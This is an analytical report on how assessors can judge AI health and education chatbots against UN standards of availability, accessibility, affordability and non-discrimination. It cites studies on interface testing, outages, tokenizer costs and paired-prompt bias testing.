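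In *Artificial intelligence and social equities*, an editorial introducing eight articles, Akiba and Albright (2026) go further, arguing that harm from algorithms is rarely a purely technical failure and usually reflects whose data, language and experience the builders treated as the default. They write that equity "cannot be retrofitted". On this view, adding a language menu may do far too little to fix a service whose builders ignored that language from the start.

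The criticism is fair as an account of causes, although some of the eight articles are conceptual and their claims have not yet been tested empirically. FarmerChat's shorter registration suggests that builders can fix at least some barriers after release. An assessor can use the smallest change that would stop a harm to identify who can stop it now, but not to explain how the harm arose. A service that needs the same small fix for one group after another probably has a larger design fault.

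### Failures that arise only in the exchange

Some failures come from the answer and the service together. For example, a user asks which painkiller to take but does not mention that she is pregnant, and the chatbot does not ask. Its answer may suit most people who send the same question but be dangerous for her.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured this effect. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions on health and personal finance. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the rating of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

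To test whether users could close the gap by describing their circumstances, the researchers added up to five facts to the questions. Neither the facts professionals thought relevant to safety nor those users said they would be likely to mention fully closed it. The study is exploratory, and the researchers did not validate the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

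Other failures develop over a longer exchange. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests how harm emerges over several turns of mental-health counselling. An evaluator who grades replies one at a time cannot see this. In education, *CIRCLE* (2026) uses the example of teachers and students relying too much on chatbots, which may change teaching and learning over time. A pupil could gradually stop trying to solve problems even if every answer were correct.

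The sorting procedure still works for these cases, because someone can usually fix the failure. The deployer could instruct the chatbot to ask about pregnancy before it recommends a drug, or put the question on a form. But an assessor would not find the failure by checking the model and the product separately. Testing therefore has to come before sorting, and it has to include people using the whole service.

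That means testing through the interface that users see. Researchers usually test models through an API, a direct connection for programmers, because it is cheaper and easier to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both routes to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine test sets, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the interface, so the researchers could match versions only approximately.

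The gap is far larger for some behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. An assessor who saw only the API results would have marked the service down for a failure its users rarely encountered. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller and the interface did worse than the API, so no simple correction would convert one score into the other. Results from the same API were reversed two months later, which is another reason to record the date of a test.

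Testing with real users can also improve or worsen a service's result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), compared fixed prompts, deliberate attempts to make applications fail, and ordinary use by volunteers. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. On a risk scale where 10 is worst, a travel planner's score rose from 0.72 with fixed prompts to 2.36 in ordinary use, while a meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.80. The fixed tests had only five prompts for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, and the scores for ordinary use included the users' own opinions. The figures are therefore a reason not to rely on one method, but they do not measure the size of the gap between methods.

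Schwartz and Waters argue that evaluators should treat differences between users as information rather than averaging them out. For a health chatbot, the testers should therefore include people with poor reading skills, old phones and chronic illnesses, and the graders should know their circumstances. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) adds a step before any testing, which is to ask the people who decide on the deployment, and those it affects, what risks matter and how accountability works. The paper describes this as a repeatable process and does not prescribe particular standards. An assessor can check some deployment requirements, such as prices, storage rules and clinic addresses, without using the chatbot.

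When a test of the whole service finds a bad answer, the assessor can send the same prompt through the API to look for the cause. The model is a likely source if the fault persists, and the product may be responsible if it disappears. This is only a clue, because Wang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the interface's behaviour even after varying the instructions and other settings that outsiders can change. An assessor who cannot locate the fault should record the failure and ask the deployer, who can look inside the product, to find the cause.

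## Checking availability: supply, continuity and whether AI counts as staff

Under General Comment 14, health services are available if they function and the country has enough of them. For an AI service, an assessor can check who may use it and how much, how often it fails, what happens when the company changes or withdraws the model, and who takes over when the AI cannot help. These checks extend the Committee's wording by analogy. Whether AI counts as staff is a harder question. Both general comments list trained staff among the things a service needs, and a government short of nurses or teachers may want to count AI among them.

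### Who may use the service, and how much

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). That figure leaves out everyone who cannot get the service. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a feature that connects a user's medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. It was open only to US users aged 18 and older, on the web and iOS, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). People in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not use it, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* reports. An assessor in Germany should therefore mark the general chatbot as available and the health feature as unavailable.

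A waiting list does not count as a functioning service. On an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI invited users in all its supported countries outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to sign up, but the July launch covered only one of those countries. The assessor should also find out whether company policy or national law keeps a feature out of a country, because that determines who could make it available there.

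An age limit may protect teenagers, but it becomes a failure if they have no suitable service elsewhere. Under General Comment 14, adolescents' right to health depends on youth-friendly care that respects their privacy.

Usage limits affect whether there is enough of a service. Suppose a free AI tutor allows 20 messages an evening and a pupil needs 40 to finish her homework. The tutor is available for only half the work, even though it is online all evening. An assessor should carry out typical tasks on the plan that most people use, and note whether the service stops, makes them wait or switches to a weaker model before the tasks are finished. If users can pay for a higher limit, the price is a matter of economic accessibility.

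### Outages

International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that the monitoring service IsDown counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in the 90 days to late October 2026. IsDown classed one as major, and the median incident lasted just under two hours. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*, a second monitor, Pulsetic, recorded over 100 ChatGPT incidents in the three months to mid-November. The two periods are about equally long and largely overlap, so the services probably define incidents differently.

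Neither count measures how long ChatGPT was unusable. Multiplying the 45 incidents by their median length of two hours, which gives 90 hours or about 4 percent of the period, does not give a reliable estimate, because a median is not an average and many incidents affected only one feature. For example, IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident of 23 hours and 29 minutes. For most of that time, the only official notices were about delayed cost data for developers. Errors in conversations appeared in the last five hours, and OpenAI's notice mentioned only users of the Free and Go plans.

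User complaints can mislead too. A December article in International Business Times, also titled *Is ChatGPT Down?*, describes an early-morning fault that affected usage reports for business customers, but the chatbot kept working. Yet more than 80 percent of the complaints on the tracking site Downdetector at that time were about ChatGPT.

A better indicator is the share of requests that fail for the people in question. An assessor can measure it by sending a test message every few minutes from their country and on their plan. Country and plan both matter. An incident on 22 October affected users in India, Japan and South Korea. Another, on 25 November, affected the Education plan among others, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026). It began at 11:49 UTC, during the school day in much of Europe and Africa. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems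 on 25 November 2026* (2026) puts its length at 4 hours and 24 minutes.

How much downtime is acceptable depends on what the service is used for. A two-hour outage may only delay homework, but it could be dangerous for someone who relies on a chatbot to decide whether chest pain is urgent. A health service needs a backup that does not depend on AI, such as a telephone line, because a second chatbot may fail at the same time as the first. When ChatGPT went down on 3 September, there were also reports of problems with Claude and Grok around the same time.

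### When a model changes or disappears

A service can stay online and still lose something that users relied on. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of delusional conversations, results from the same API reversed within two months. A clinic that had checked whether its chatbot referred people to help would have had to check again. Deployers should therefore test each replacement model and, if the developer allows it, keep the old version running until the new one passes.

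Withdrawal is worse because users may lose their records along with the service. Shaheed warns that a company's bankruptcy can leave schools without a management system, their data or a lasting replacement, and cites news of the 2024 bankruptcy of Byju's, an online-learning company. Doucet (2026) argues in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a report for the teachers' federation Education International, that this dependence begins with the contract. When a ministry or school board signs with a technology company, he says, it also takes on the company's view of what counts as data and progress.

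An assessor should therefore read the contract and look for:

- enough notice to test and introduce a replacement, which for a school may mean until the end of the school year;
- a right to export pupils' work or patients' records in a form that another service can use;
- a second supplier, or staff who can take the work back.

The Committee mentions continuity for privately supplied water and electricity, so continuity applies to a private AI service only by analogy. But a ministry that makes patients depend on a company's model has to plan for losing access to it.

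### People to refer to

Referring a chatbot user to a counsellor helps only if a counsellor answers. Under General Comment 14, States must provide enough hospitals and clinics, and must support institutions that offer counselling and mental health services, with fair distribution across the country. The assessor can call the numbers that the chatbot gives, including at night and at weekends, and record the waiting times. The services also need enough capacity. If a chatbot sends 500 people a week to a line that can take 200 calls a week, 300 of them get no help from the referral.

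Many places do not have the staff. In 2016, the World Health Organization estimated that by 2030 the world would have 18 million fewer health workers than universal health coverage requires. Doucet cites a projected shortage of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by the same year.

### Whether AI counts as staff

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires "trained medical and professional personnel receiving domestically competitive salaries". A model earns no salary, so "personnel" can only mean people. On this reading, an AI service can add to a country's services but not to its staff, so a ministry that replaces ten nurses with a chatbot has reduced its staff by ten, however good the chatbot is.

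One objection to counting only staff is that patients need answers, whoever gives them. A chatbot that answers a question as well as a nurse would has done part of a nurse's work, and ignoring this would understate supply. An assessor can count both the staff and the work done.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a week call a public nurse helpline. Of these, 300 have simple questions that a chatbot could answer equally well, and 700 have harder problems that need a nurse. The nurses have time for 600 calls and take them in the order they arrive, so they handle about 180 simple questions and 420 harder problems.

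| Arrangement | Simple questions answered | Harder problems that reach a nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses only | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Chatbot and all the nurses | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Chatbot and half the nurses | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Chatbot only | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If the ministry adds the chatbot and keeps all the nurses, supply increases by half. If it then dismisses half the nurses, the total returns to 600 and the ministry could report that nothing was lost, although 120 fewer people with harder problems would reach a nurse each week. These figures are correct only if the chatbot recognises every problem that needs a nurse, which the assessor would have to test.

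The example also leaves out the time staff spend checking AI. Doucet cites research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in which teachers described doing less of their own planning but spending more time reviewing and repairing what the AI had produced.

### The argument that States may owe access to medical AI

Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that States may have a duty to provide medical AI. They start from the treaty's phrase "highest attainable standard" of health, because technology raises the standard that is attainable. Vaccines, they point out, became part of the right to health once they were effective and affordable. Medical AI could become part of it too, either by doing existing work more efficiently, such as reading scans, or by making new kinds of care possible, such as treatment based on a patient's genes.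 In their view, if medical AI substantially improves care or brings care to many more people, a State should not restrict it unnecessarily and should pay for it when it reasonably can.

The duty is conditional, and its main limits are:

- Cost: the AI has to be cost-effective and affordable for the State in question. A State that cannot afford it yet should plan for it.
- Evidence: the AI has to improve on existing care, which also has errors and biases.
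- Priorities: AI does not come before basic needs such as safe food and water, and a State may choose another measure that would bring the same benefit.

Nobody would have a right to a particular model, just as nobody has a right to a particular brand of paracetamol.

Much of the evidence Prince and colleagues cite is about tools that work alongside clinicians. One is an AI model from Singapore that checks scans for narrowing of the lower spine. It could help most in areas with few or no radiologists, but patients there would still need a specialist to treat them. In the cited study closest to a health chatbot, language models scored 88.8 percent on general wellness questions, while fourth-year medical students scored 92.6 percent. The study tested GPT-4 and the even older BERT, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

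The paper gives only limited support for replacing staff. Prince and colleagues write that AI "need not replace doctors" to be useful. They accept slightly lower quality if significantly more people gain access to adequate care, but they don't consider a better overall result enough if those left worse off come mostly from already disadvantaged groups.

They also call the choice between AI and ordinary health care a false one, because States should pursue every cost-effective measure. That does not help a ministry that can afford a chatbot or a helpline but not both. They name only two core obligations, non-discrimination and a national plan, whereas General Comment 14 lists six, including providing essential drugs, minimum essential food and safe water. Meeting all six leaves a poor State with less money for AI.

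### The argument against replacing teachers

Shaheed argues that digital education "should never replace on-site schooling with teachers", because education is a collective and social activity and children learn at school to live together. A pupil who studies alone with an AI tutor could miss this. Shaheed accepts that AI can improve availability by offering lessons at any time and place, but recommends combining it with human tutors. She also reports that some trusts that run groups of schools in England use AI to "rationalize the workforce", with teachers working across several schools or teaching remotely.

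Shaheed's "never" is an expert's reading rather than existing law. The Committee gives distance learning as an example of physical accessibility, so a State can lawfully use technology to reach a child who has no school nearby. Her rule is most convincing where a school exists or the State could provide one. Elsewhere, an AI tutor may be the best education a child can get for now, but the State still has to work towards providing a school with teachers.

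Teachers' organisations largely agree with Shaheed. At a meeting in Madrid in June 2026, the Spanish union leader Beatriz Garcia said AI should support teaching and never replace it, according to Education International's *Education unions demand a human centred AI* (2026). Another speaker wanted schools to pause AI use until its effects on learning are known. Nine British unions write in the National Education Union's *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech* that AI can complement human-centred education but cannot solve underfunding or teacher shortages.

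These organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake, so their opposition is not independent evidence that AI teaches badly. Doucet concedes that AI can increasingly explain and tutor. His argument is based on the other things teachers do, such as noticing confusion, building trust and taking responsibility for decisions. He warns that accountability often disappears when AI replaces professional judgement. On the separate question of whether AI tutoring improves learning, Education International's *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026) calls the benefits of personalised learning "largely unproven".

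Neither Prince and colleagues nor Shaheed defends replacing adequate staff with AI. An assessor can count AI as added supply in both health and education, but should treat the absence of people as a more serious gap in schooling. Someone with a simple health question may need only a correct answer, whereas learning with other people is part of a child's education.

### Closing a nurse helpline

Suppose a ministry launches a health chatbot and closes its nurse helpline six months later. The ministry is part of the State, so the rule on retrogressive measures applies to it directly. General Comment 14 (paragraph 32) sets out a "strong presumption" that such measures are not permissible, for health as for every other right in the Covenant.

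The rule applies only if the closure reduces people's existing enjoyment of the right. The ministry will probably say that the chatbot gives callers the same help, and to test this an assessor has to follow the people who used the helpline. In the invented example, 420 people a week with harder problems would no longer reach a nurse. The ministry might reply that the chatbot also serves thousands of people who never called. Paragraph 32 does not specify whether gains for some people can offset losses for others. But the Committee puts particular weight on vulnerable groups throughout the comment, so an increase in the total number of people served should not decide the question.

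Whether launching a chatbot is a step back also depends on what the country had before. A country that never had a helpline does not take a step back by launching the same chatbot, although its people end up with the same service. The country may still be moving too slowly towards full enjoyment of the right.

If the closure does lower enjoyment, the ministry has to prove that:

- before deciding, it considered all the alternatives with the greatest care, for example shorter opening hours or a smaller line for cases that the chatbot refers;
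- the closure is justified in light of all the rights in the Covenant, for example because the money now pays for vaccinations that protect more people from serious illness;
- it could not have kept the helpline even with full use of the resources available to it.

Saving money would therefore not be enough. A study that the ministry commissioned after people complained would not be enough either, because the Committee requires the State to consider alternatives before it acts. The most useful evidence would be a trial in which both services ran side by side, with results for callers who had urgent problems or could not use the chatbot.

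A nurse helpline is not on the Committee's list of core obligations, so closing one is not automatically a violation. But if the closure left a vulnerable group without access to health services, it could breach the core obligation of non-discriminatory access. Under General Comment 14, a lack of resources does not excuse such a breach.

The ministry should also find out how quickly it could reopen the line. If the company withdraws the model a year later, the nurses may have taken other jobs by then, and callers would have neither service.

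## Checking physical and economic access: connection, disability and price

Both general comments require services to be within "safe physical reach". For an AI service, that means people need a connection, electricity, a device and the skill to use it. This reading hardly extends the Committee's wording on education, because General Comment 13 already accepts distance learning "via modern technology" as physical access. General Comment 14, on health, has no such phrase. The nearest support there is the reading of an expert, Mofokeng, who treats connectivity as a precondition for using digital technologies.

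### Getting online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the main figures on connection. According to ITU (2026), 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet, and 2 billion do not. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. It is 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in rural areas.

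Lack of a signal explains only a small part of why people are offline. About 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, but at least a fifth of the world's population has a signal and does not use the internet. An assessor who looked only at a coverage map would count these people as served. THD's *L'IA se répand très vite*, an article on a Microsoft report from early 2026, gives figures for some of the other obstacles.

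| Condition | What to check | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Does the service work on the network people have? | 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones (ITU) |
| Electricity | Can people keep a phone charged? | 98.1% have access in the Global North, 88.9% in the Global South (THD) |
| Device | Do people own a phone that can run the service? | Over 95% own a mobile phone in high-income countries, 57% in low-income ones (ITU) |
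| Skills | Can people sign up and ask a question without help? | 70.1% have basic digital skills in the Global North, 48.2% in the Global South (THD) |

The phone figures include simple phones that cannot run an app. The deployer could reach their owners by text message or voice call.

A person must meet all four conditions to use the service, and a separate percentage for each condition does not show how many people meet all four. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 90 have a signal, 60 have a suitable phone and 50 have the skills. At most 50 can use the service. If few of the people with phones have the skills, the number could be close to zero. The assessor therefore has to ask the same people about every condition.

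People must also be able to reach a service safely. A woman who has to borrow her husband's phone to ask a chatbot about contraception may not be able to do so safely. Mofokeng reports that relatives may deny older people the use of a device, and that some students have no safe place to use online mental health services.

### What national figures on AI use can show

Goron, in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8 percent of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8 percent in the first. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent and Ireland with 49.9 percent. Thailand's figure was 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

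An average of 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap of 12.6 percentage points is wider than the 12.1 points THD gives for the first quarter and the 9.8 points for early 2025.

These figures measure use, which is a poor substitute for access. The United States ranked only 21st, with 33.0 percent, although most people there can get online. Many of them presumably don't want or need the service. According to Heute's *KI-Boom hält an, Österreich liegt weit über dem Schnitt*, Microsoft bases its estimates on its own usage data, adjusted for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. The estimates are likely to be weakest where few people use Microsoft's products. Low use in a country is a reason to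 investigate access there, but the assessor still has to find out why people aren't using the service.

### Disabled users

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states that have joined it to make information and communications technologies accessible. It does not define a usable chat window, so an assessor can use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. The guidelines are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require AA.

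Several of the requirements matter for a chatbot:

- Screen readers, which read a page aloud to blind users, must be able to identify every button. At level AA, they must also be able to announce status messages, such as a notice that the chatbot is still searching, without the user having to look for them.
- People who cannot use a mouse must be able to do everything from a keyboard.
- Recorded videos with sound, such as a tutor's lessons, need captions.
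- Ordinary text must stand out from its background, with a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 at level AA.

A chatbot can meet level AA and still be unusable for some people. The guidelines deal with reading level only at AAA, so a chatbot could pass at AA while answering in language that a person with an intellectual disability cannot follow. The guidelines also do not require voice input, which some people with limited hand movement need. An assessor should therefore test plain language and voice input separately.

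The model can also create access problems in a well-built product. If an AI tutor explains a graph by referring to "the red line", a colour-blind pupil may not know which line it means. A blind pupil cannot use a diagram that the model draws without describing it.

European Union law requires some digital products and services to be accessible to people with disabilities. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 and covers a list of products and services, including smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online sales. Health advice and tutoring are not on the list. A company that sells a chatbot subscription to consumers online must make the sale accessible, but it is less clear that the Act covers conversations with the chatbot. Very small service companies are exempt from the Act. The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and apps of public bodies,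 so it would apply to a ministry's own chatbot, but it lets governments exempt most of what schools put online.

Automated checkers can find a missing button label, but they can't determine whether a person can complete a task. *Accessibility, Relevance, and Impact of a Symptom Monitoring Tool* (Washington, Parker Oliver and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test this, using ENVISION, a web application in which families caring for dying patients at home record symptoms for the hospice team. The researchers watched 10 family caregivers and 24 hospice staff sign in, set a password, and enter or interpret data while thinking aloud. Participants generally found the tool useful, but its main weakness was that people with little technical knowledge had trouble operating it. ENVISION is not a chatbot, but the same method would suit one.

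The researchers' framework for accessibility covers the cost and availability of the internet, the device and the tool. It also covers whether people with different sensory abilities can perceive the tool, whether people with different physical abilities and technical skills can operate it, and whether users can understand its output. The sample probably understates the difficulties, because every participant could join a video call in English and all ten caregivers had at least some education after secondary school. An assessor also has to recruit offline to find the people a service excludes.

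In an article that Akiba and Albright introduce, Waters argues that developers should audit accessibility at every stage of building an AI system. An assessor usually arrives after release, but can ask the deployer for records of earlier tests with disabled users. The assessor should also repeat the basic checks after each redesign, since an update can break a button that worked before.

### What a month of access costs

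The Covenant requires primary education to be free, so a State primary school should not set homework that pupils can do only with a paid AI subscription.

The global median price of a basic monthly mobile data package fell to 1.2 percent of gross national income per person in 2026, according to ITU, but the median in the least developed countries was 6.1 percent. The Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body, set a target of no more than 2 percent, and three in ten economies miss it for both mobile and fixed connections. ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) reports that subscribers in low-income economies spend, on average, about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile data as those in high-income economies.

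Mobile data takes up a larger share of income for poorer households than averages suggest. In nine out of ten low-income economies, 5 GB of mobile data costs more than 10 percent of average monthly income, according to ITU (2025). For the poorest 40 percent of earners in low-income and least developed countries, the share is about 20 percent. In high-income economies, the mobile packages in ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2024) cost between 0.4 and 0.6 percent of average monthly income.

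The following example applies these shares to invented incomes and adds an invented subscription at two prices, $20 and $5 a month.

| User | Monthly income | Data | Data alone | Data and $20 plan | Data and $5 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earner, rich country | $4,000 | $20 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Average earner, poor country | $80 | $8 | 10% | 35% | 16% |
| Low earner, poor country | $40 | $8 | 20% | 70% | 33% |

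The $20 subscription costs the same everywhere, but it takes half the low earner's income and 0.5 percent of the average income in the rich country. A regional price of $5 helps a great deal but still leaves the low earner paying a third of her income. Data charges put even a free chatbot above the 2 percent target for both users in the poor country. That target is for broadband and has no legal force for AI services, so an assessor who borrows it should present it as an analogy.

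An assessor should report two figures, because people also use data to call relatives or send money, and it would be unfair to count the whole data package as a cost of the chatbot. For someone who is offline, the figure is the full cost of getting connected. For someone who already has data, it is only the cost of the data the conversations use, which is small for text and larger for voice. People who need voice because they cannot see or read the screen may therefore pay more for the same advice. The deployer or phone company could remove that cost by waiving the data charges, as happened with FarmerChat.

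Visiting a free clinic also costs money. Mofokeng notes that remote care can save patients travel costs and unpaid time off work. If the low earner in the table loses $2 in wages and pays a $1 bus fare for each clinic visit, her $8 of data costs nearly as much as three visits. The chatbot saves her money only if she already has the data or if it replaces at least three trips a month.

### What free plans leave out

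A free plan removes the subscription price from this calculation, but companies commonly limit its messages, file uploads and voice time, and reserve their strongest models for subscribers. Cheaper plans may also be less reliable, as OpenAI's outage of 17 November suggests.

Losing image generation on a free plan does little harm to a person seeking health information, but losing voice may shut out someone who cannot read, and losing file uploads may prevent a benefits claimant from showing the chatbot a rejection letter. An assessor can check how much a plan's limits matter by running the same tasks on the free and paid plans. If only the paid plan gives the right dose of a medicine, the service is charging for safe information, and the assessor should record a failure of economic accessibility as well as one of quality.

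### Why the same question can cost more in another language

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. The software that splits the text, called a tokenizer, keeps common sequences whole. Developers build it from samples of text in which English is usually plentiful, so it often breaks words in less common languages into many small pieces.

This affects cost because AI companies usually charge deployers per token. Suppose a tutoring lesson takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, and a school can pay for 3 million tokens a month. The school can give 3,000 lessons in English but only 1,000 in the other language. A pupil on a consumer plan would reach a token limit sooner in the other language, but not a message limit. Longer token sequences also take more time to generate and leave less room within the limit on how much text the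 model can consider at once.

The difference depends heavily on the tokenizer. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published the token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. With the previous tokenizer, the greeting took 145 tokens in Gujarati, more than five times the 27 it took in English. With the new one, it took 33 and 24, a ratio of about 1.4. A single greeting chosen by the company is weak evidence, and newer models may use other tokenizers. But the example shows that a developer can remove most of the extra cost, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as inherent to the language.

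The assessor can easily measure the current difference by having a translator prepare the same 20 questions in each language, sending them to the model, and comparing the token counts the API reports for the questions and the answers. Longer answers also raise the count, so the assessor should check whether the extra tokens come from the tokenizer or from the model writing more.

### Advice that assumes money or transport

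A chatbot that is free and easy to connect to can still fail on economic accessibility if its advice is expensive to follow. *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for exercise plans in the United States. The researchers divided 2,956 counties into three groups by income, education, poverty, unemployment and insurance coverage. They wrote 108 profiles of invented people, such as an office worker at risk of high blood pressure, and changed their income, insurance or county while keeping their health needs the same.

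A DeepSeek model wrote an exercise plan for each profile under three sets of instructions. The researchers scored every plan on how much money, transport, gym use and equipment it required, with higher scores meaning greater demands. They also checked whether it met the basic US guidelines on the amount and intensity of exercise. In a fourth approach, a program chose between the plans written under the second and third sets of instructions. It selected a plan that met the guidelines over one that didn't, and the less demanding plan if both did.

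| Instructions | Average demand score | Gap between richer and poorer counties | Plans that met the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 2.139 | 0.306 | 1.9% |
| Follow the exercise guidelines | 2.241 | 0.291 | 25% |
| Also avoid stereotypes and prefer low-cost options | 1.824 | 0.139 | 4.6% |
| Program chooses between two plans | 1.861 | 0.139 | 25% |

The gap is positive because the model gave more demanding plans to people in richer counties. It partly inferred what people could afford from where they lived. This generally gave cheaper advice to people with less money, but a poor person in a rich county could get a plan built around a gym she cannot afford. Asking about her budget would avoid that mistake.

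For economic accessibility, how much the advice demands of poor users is a more useful measure than the gap, because advice with a small gap can still be unaffordable. In a smaller test with 36 profiles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest gap under the ordinary request (0.875) but the lowest average demand (1.319), while GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest gap (0.417) and the highest average demand (2.694). Ranking the models by gap alone would put the one with the most demanding plans first.

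The low-cost instructions worked better on some models than on others. They reduced the gap to 0.208 for Gemini and 0.292 for GPT-5.4 mini. For GLM-5, average demand fell but the gap remained at 0.750. A deployer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that helped with one model will help with another.

Bao and colleagues chose the weights in their score themselves. The main DeepSeek result held under six other weightings, but nobody has checked whether the score matches what real people find hard to afford. The profiles contain little information about disability, and the study did not measure whether anyone followed a plan. The study is good evidence that a model's advice contains assumptions about money and transport and that instructions can change them, but it does not show how many people those assumptions exclude.

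An assessor elsewhere can adapt the method by asking a chatbot the same question with and without a stated budget, then listing everything each answer requires a person to buy or travel to. Local users can judge which items they cannot afford or get to. The cheapest advice is not always the best, as the low rate of guideline-compliant plans in the table's third row illustrates. Someone recovering from a heart attack may need supervised exercise. If she cannot afford it, the chatbot should still tell her she needs it, and the State is accountable for the missing care.

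## Checking equal service across languages and groups

A health chatbot may give some people worse answers than others, even when they can all connect to it and afford it. If the quality varies by language, sex or disability, the service may fail on non-discrimination, which both general comments treat as part of accessibility.

### When a gap becomes discrimination

In paragraph 18 of General Comment 14, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads the Covenant as banning discrimination in access to health care on grounds including language, disability, social status, sex, sexual orientation, race, religion, political opinion, health status, birth, national origin and property. The ban covers discrimination that has the "intention or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of the right to health.

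The word "effect" matters for AI because a chatbot can serve a group badly without anyone having planned it. For example, a chatbot might answer everyone but give wrong doses more often to Zulu speakers. The Committee also warns that a poor choice of health investments can lead to discrimination that "may not be overt". A ministry makes a similar choice if it pays to test its chatbot only in English.

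*General Comment No. 20* (2009), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably for a reason related to a prohibited ground. A chatbot would do this if it treated chest pain as less serious in women. Indirect discrimination comes from a practice that looks neutral but affects one group disproportionately. The Committee's example is a school that requires a birth certificate, which some ethnic minorities may not have.

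A chatbot that gives worse answers to misspelt questions could discriminate indirectly even though spelling is not a prohibited ground, because people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language are likely to make more mistakes. The Committee also protects people perceived as members of a group, so worse answers could still be discriminatory if the model misidentified the writer.

A gap in a test is still only a candidate breach. A finding of discrimination also needs:

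- a link between the gap and a prohibited ground;
- an effect on the right itself, since a shorter answer with the same advice may harm nobody;
- the lack of a "reasonable and objective" justification, which requires a legitimate aim and means in proportion to it;
- a State that is responsible, either because it runs the service or because it failed to regulate it.

For a company's own chatbot, the finding would be against the State, which must adopt measures, including legislation, to prevent private bodies from discriminating.

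A State can cite a lack of resources only if it has made every effort, as a priority, to use the resources it has to eliminate the discrimination. The Committee is more lenient about which languages a service must offer. It says information about public services should be available in minority languages "as far as possible", so leaving out a language with few speakers is not automatically discrimination. It is harder to defend a ministry that offers a chatbot in such a language but lets it give dangerous answers.

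Outsiders can often find a gap in service but not its cause, because the deployer holds the records. In formal complaints, the Committee would place the burden of proof on the only party that knows the facts. An assessor can apply the same rule by asking the deployer to explain any gap that outsiders find.

### Two ways to test

An assessor compares languages by asking the same questions in each one and scoring the answers against an expert-approved reference. To compare users, the assessor uses paired-prompt testing, which keeps the language and the medical case the same and changes one thing about the person asking.

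Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, show how to build the pairs. They started with patients' messages and summaries of cancer cases, and removed those in which sex matters medically, such as cases of ovarian cancer. They then had a language model rewrite each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding hesitant words such as "maybe", and adding exclamations and words such as "really". They asked the models under test whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

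The researchers asked 36 medical students the same questions, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Human answers help check the rewriting, because if people with medical training also change their advice, the new wording may have accidentally altered the case.

An assessor can build other pairs in the same way. One version of a question about a sprained ankle might mention that the user has HIV. Another might contain spelling mistakes that local users make. Bao and colleagues used this design in their study of exercise plans, varying income and place of residence.

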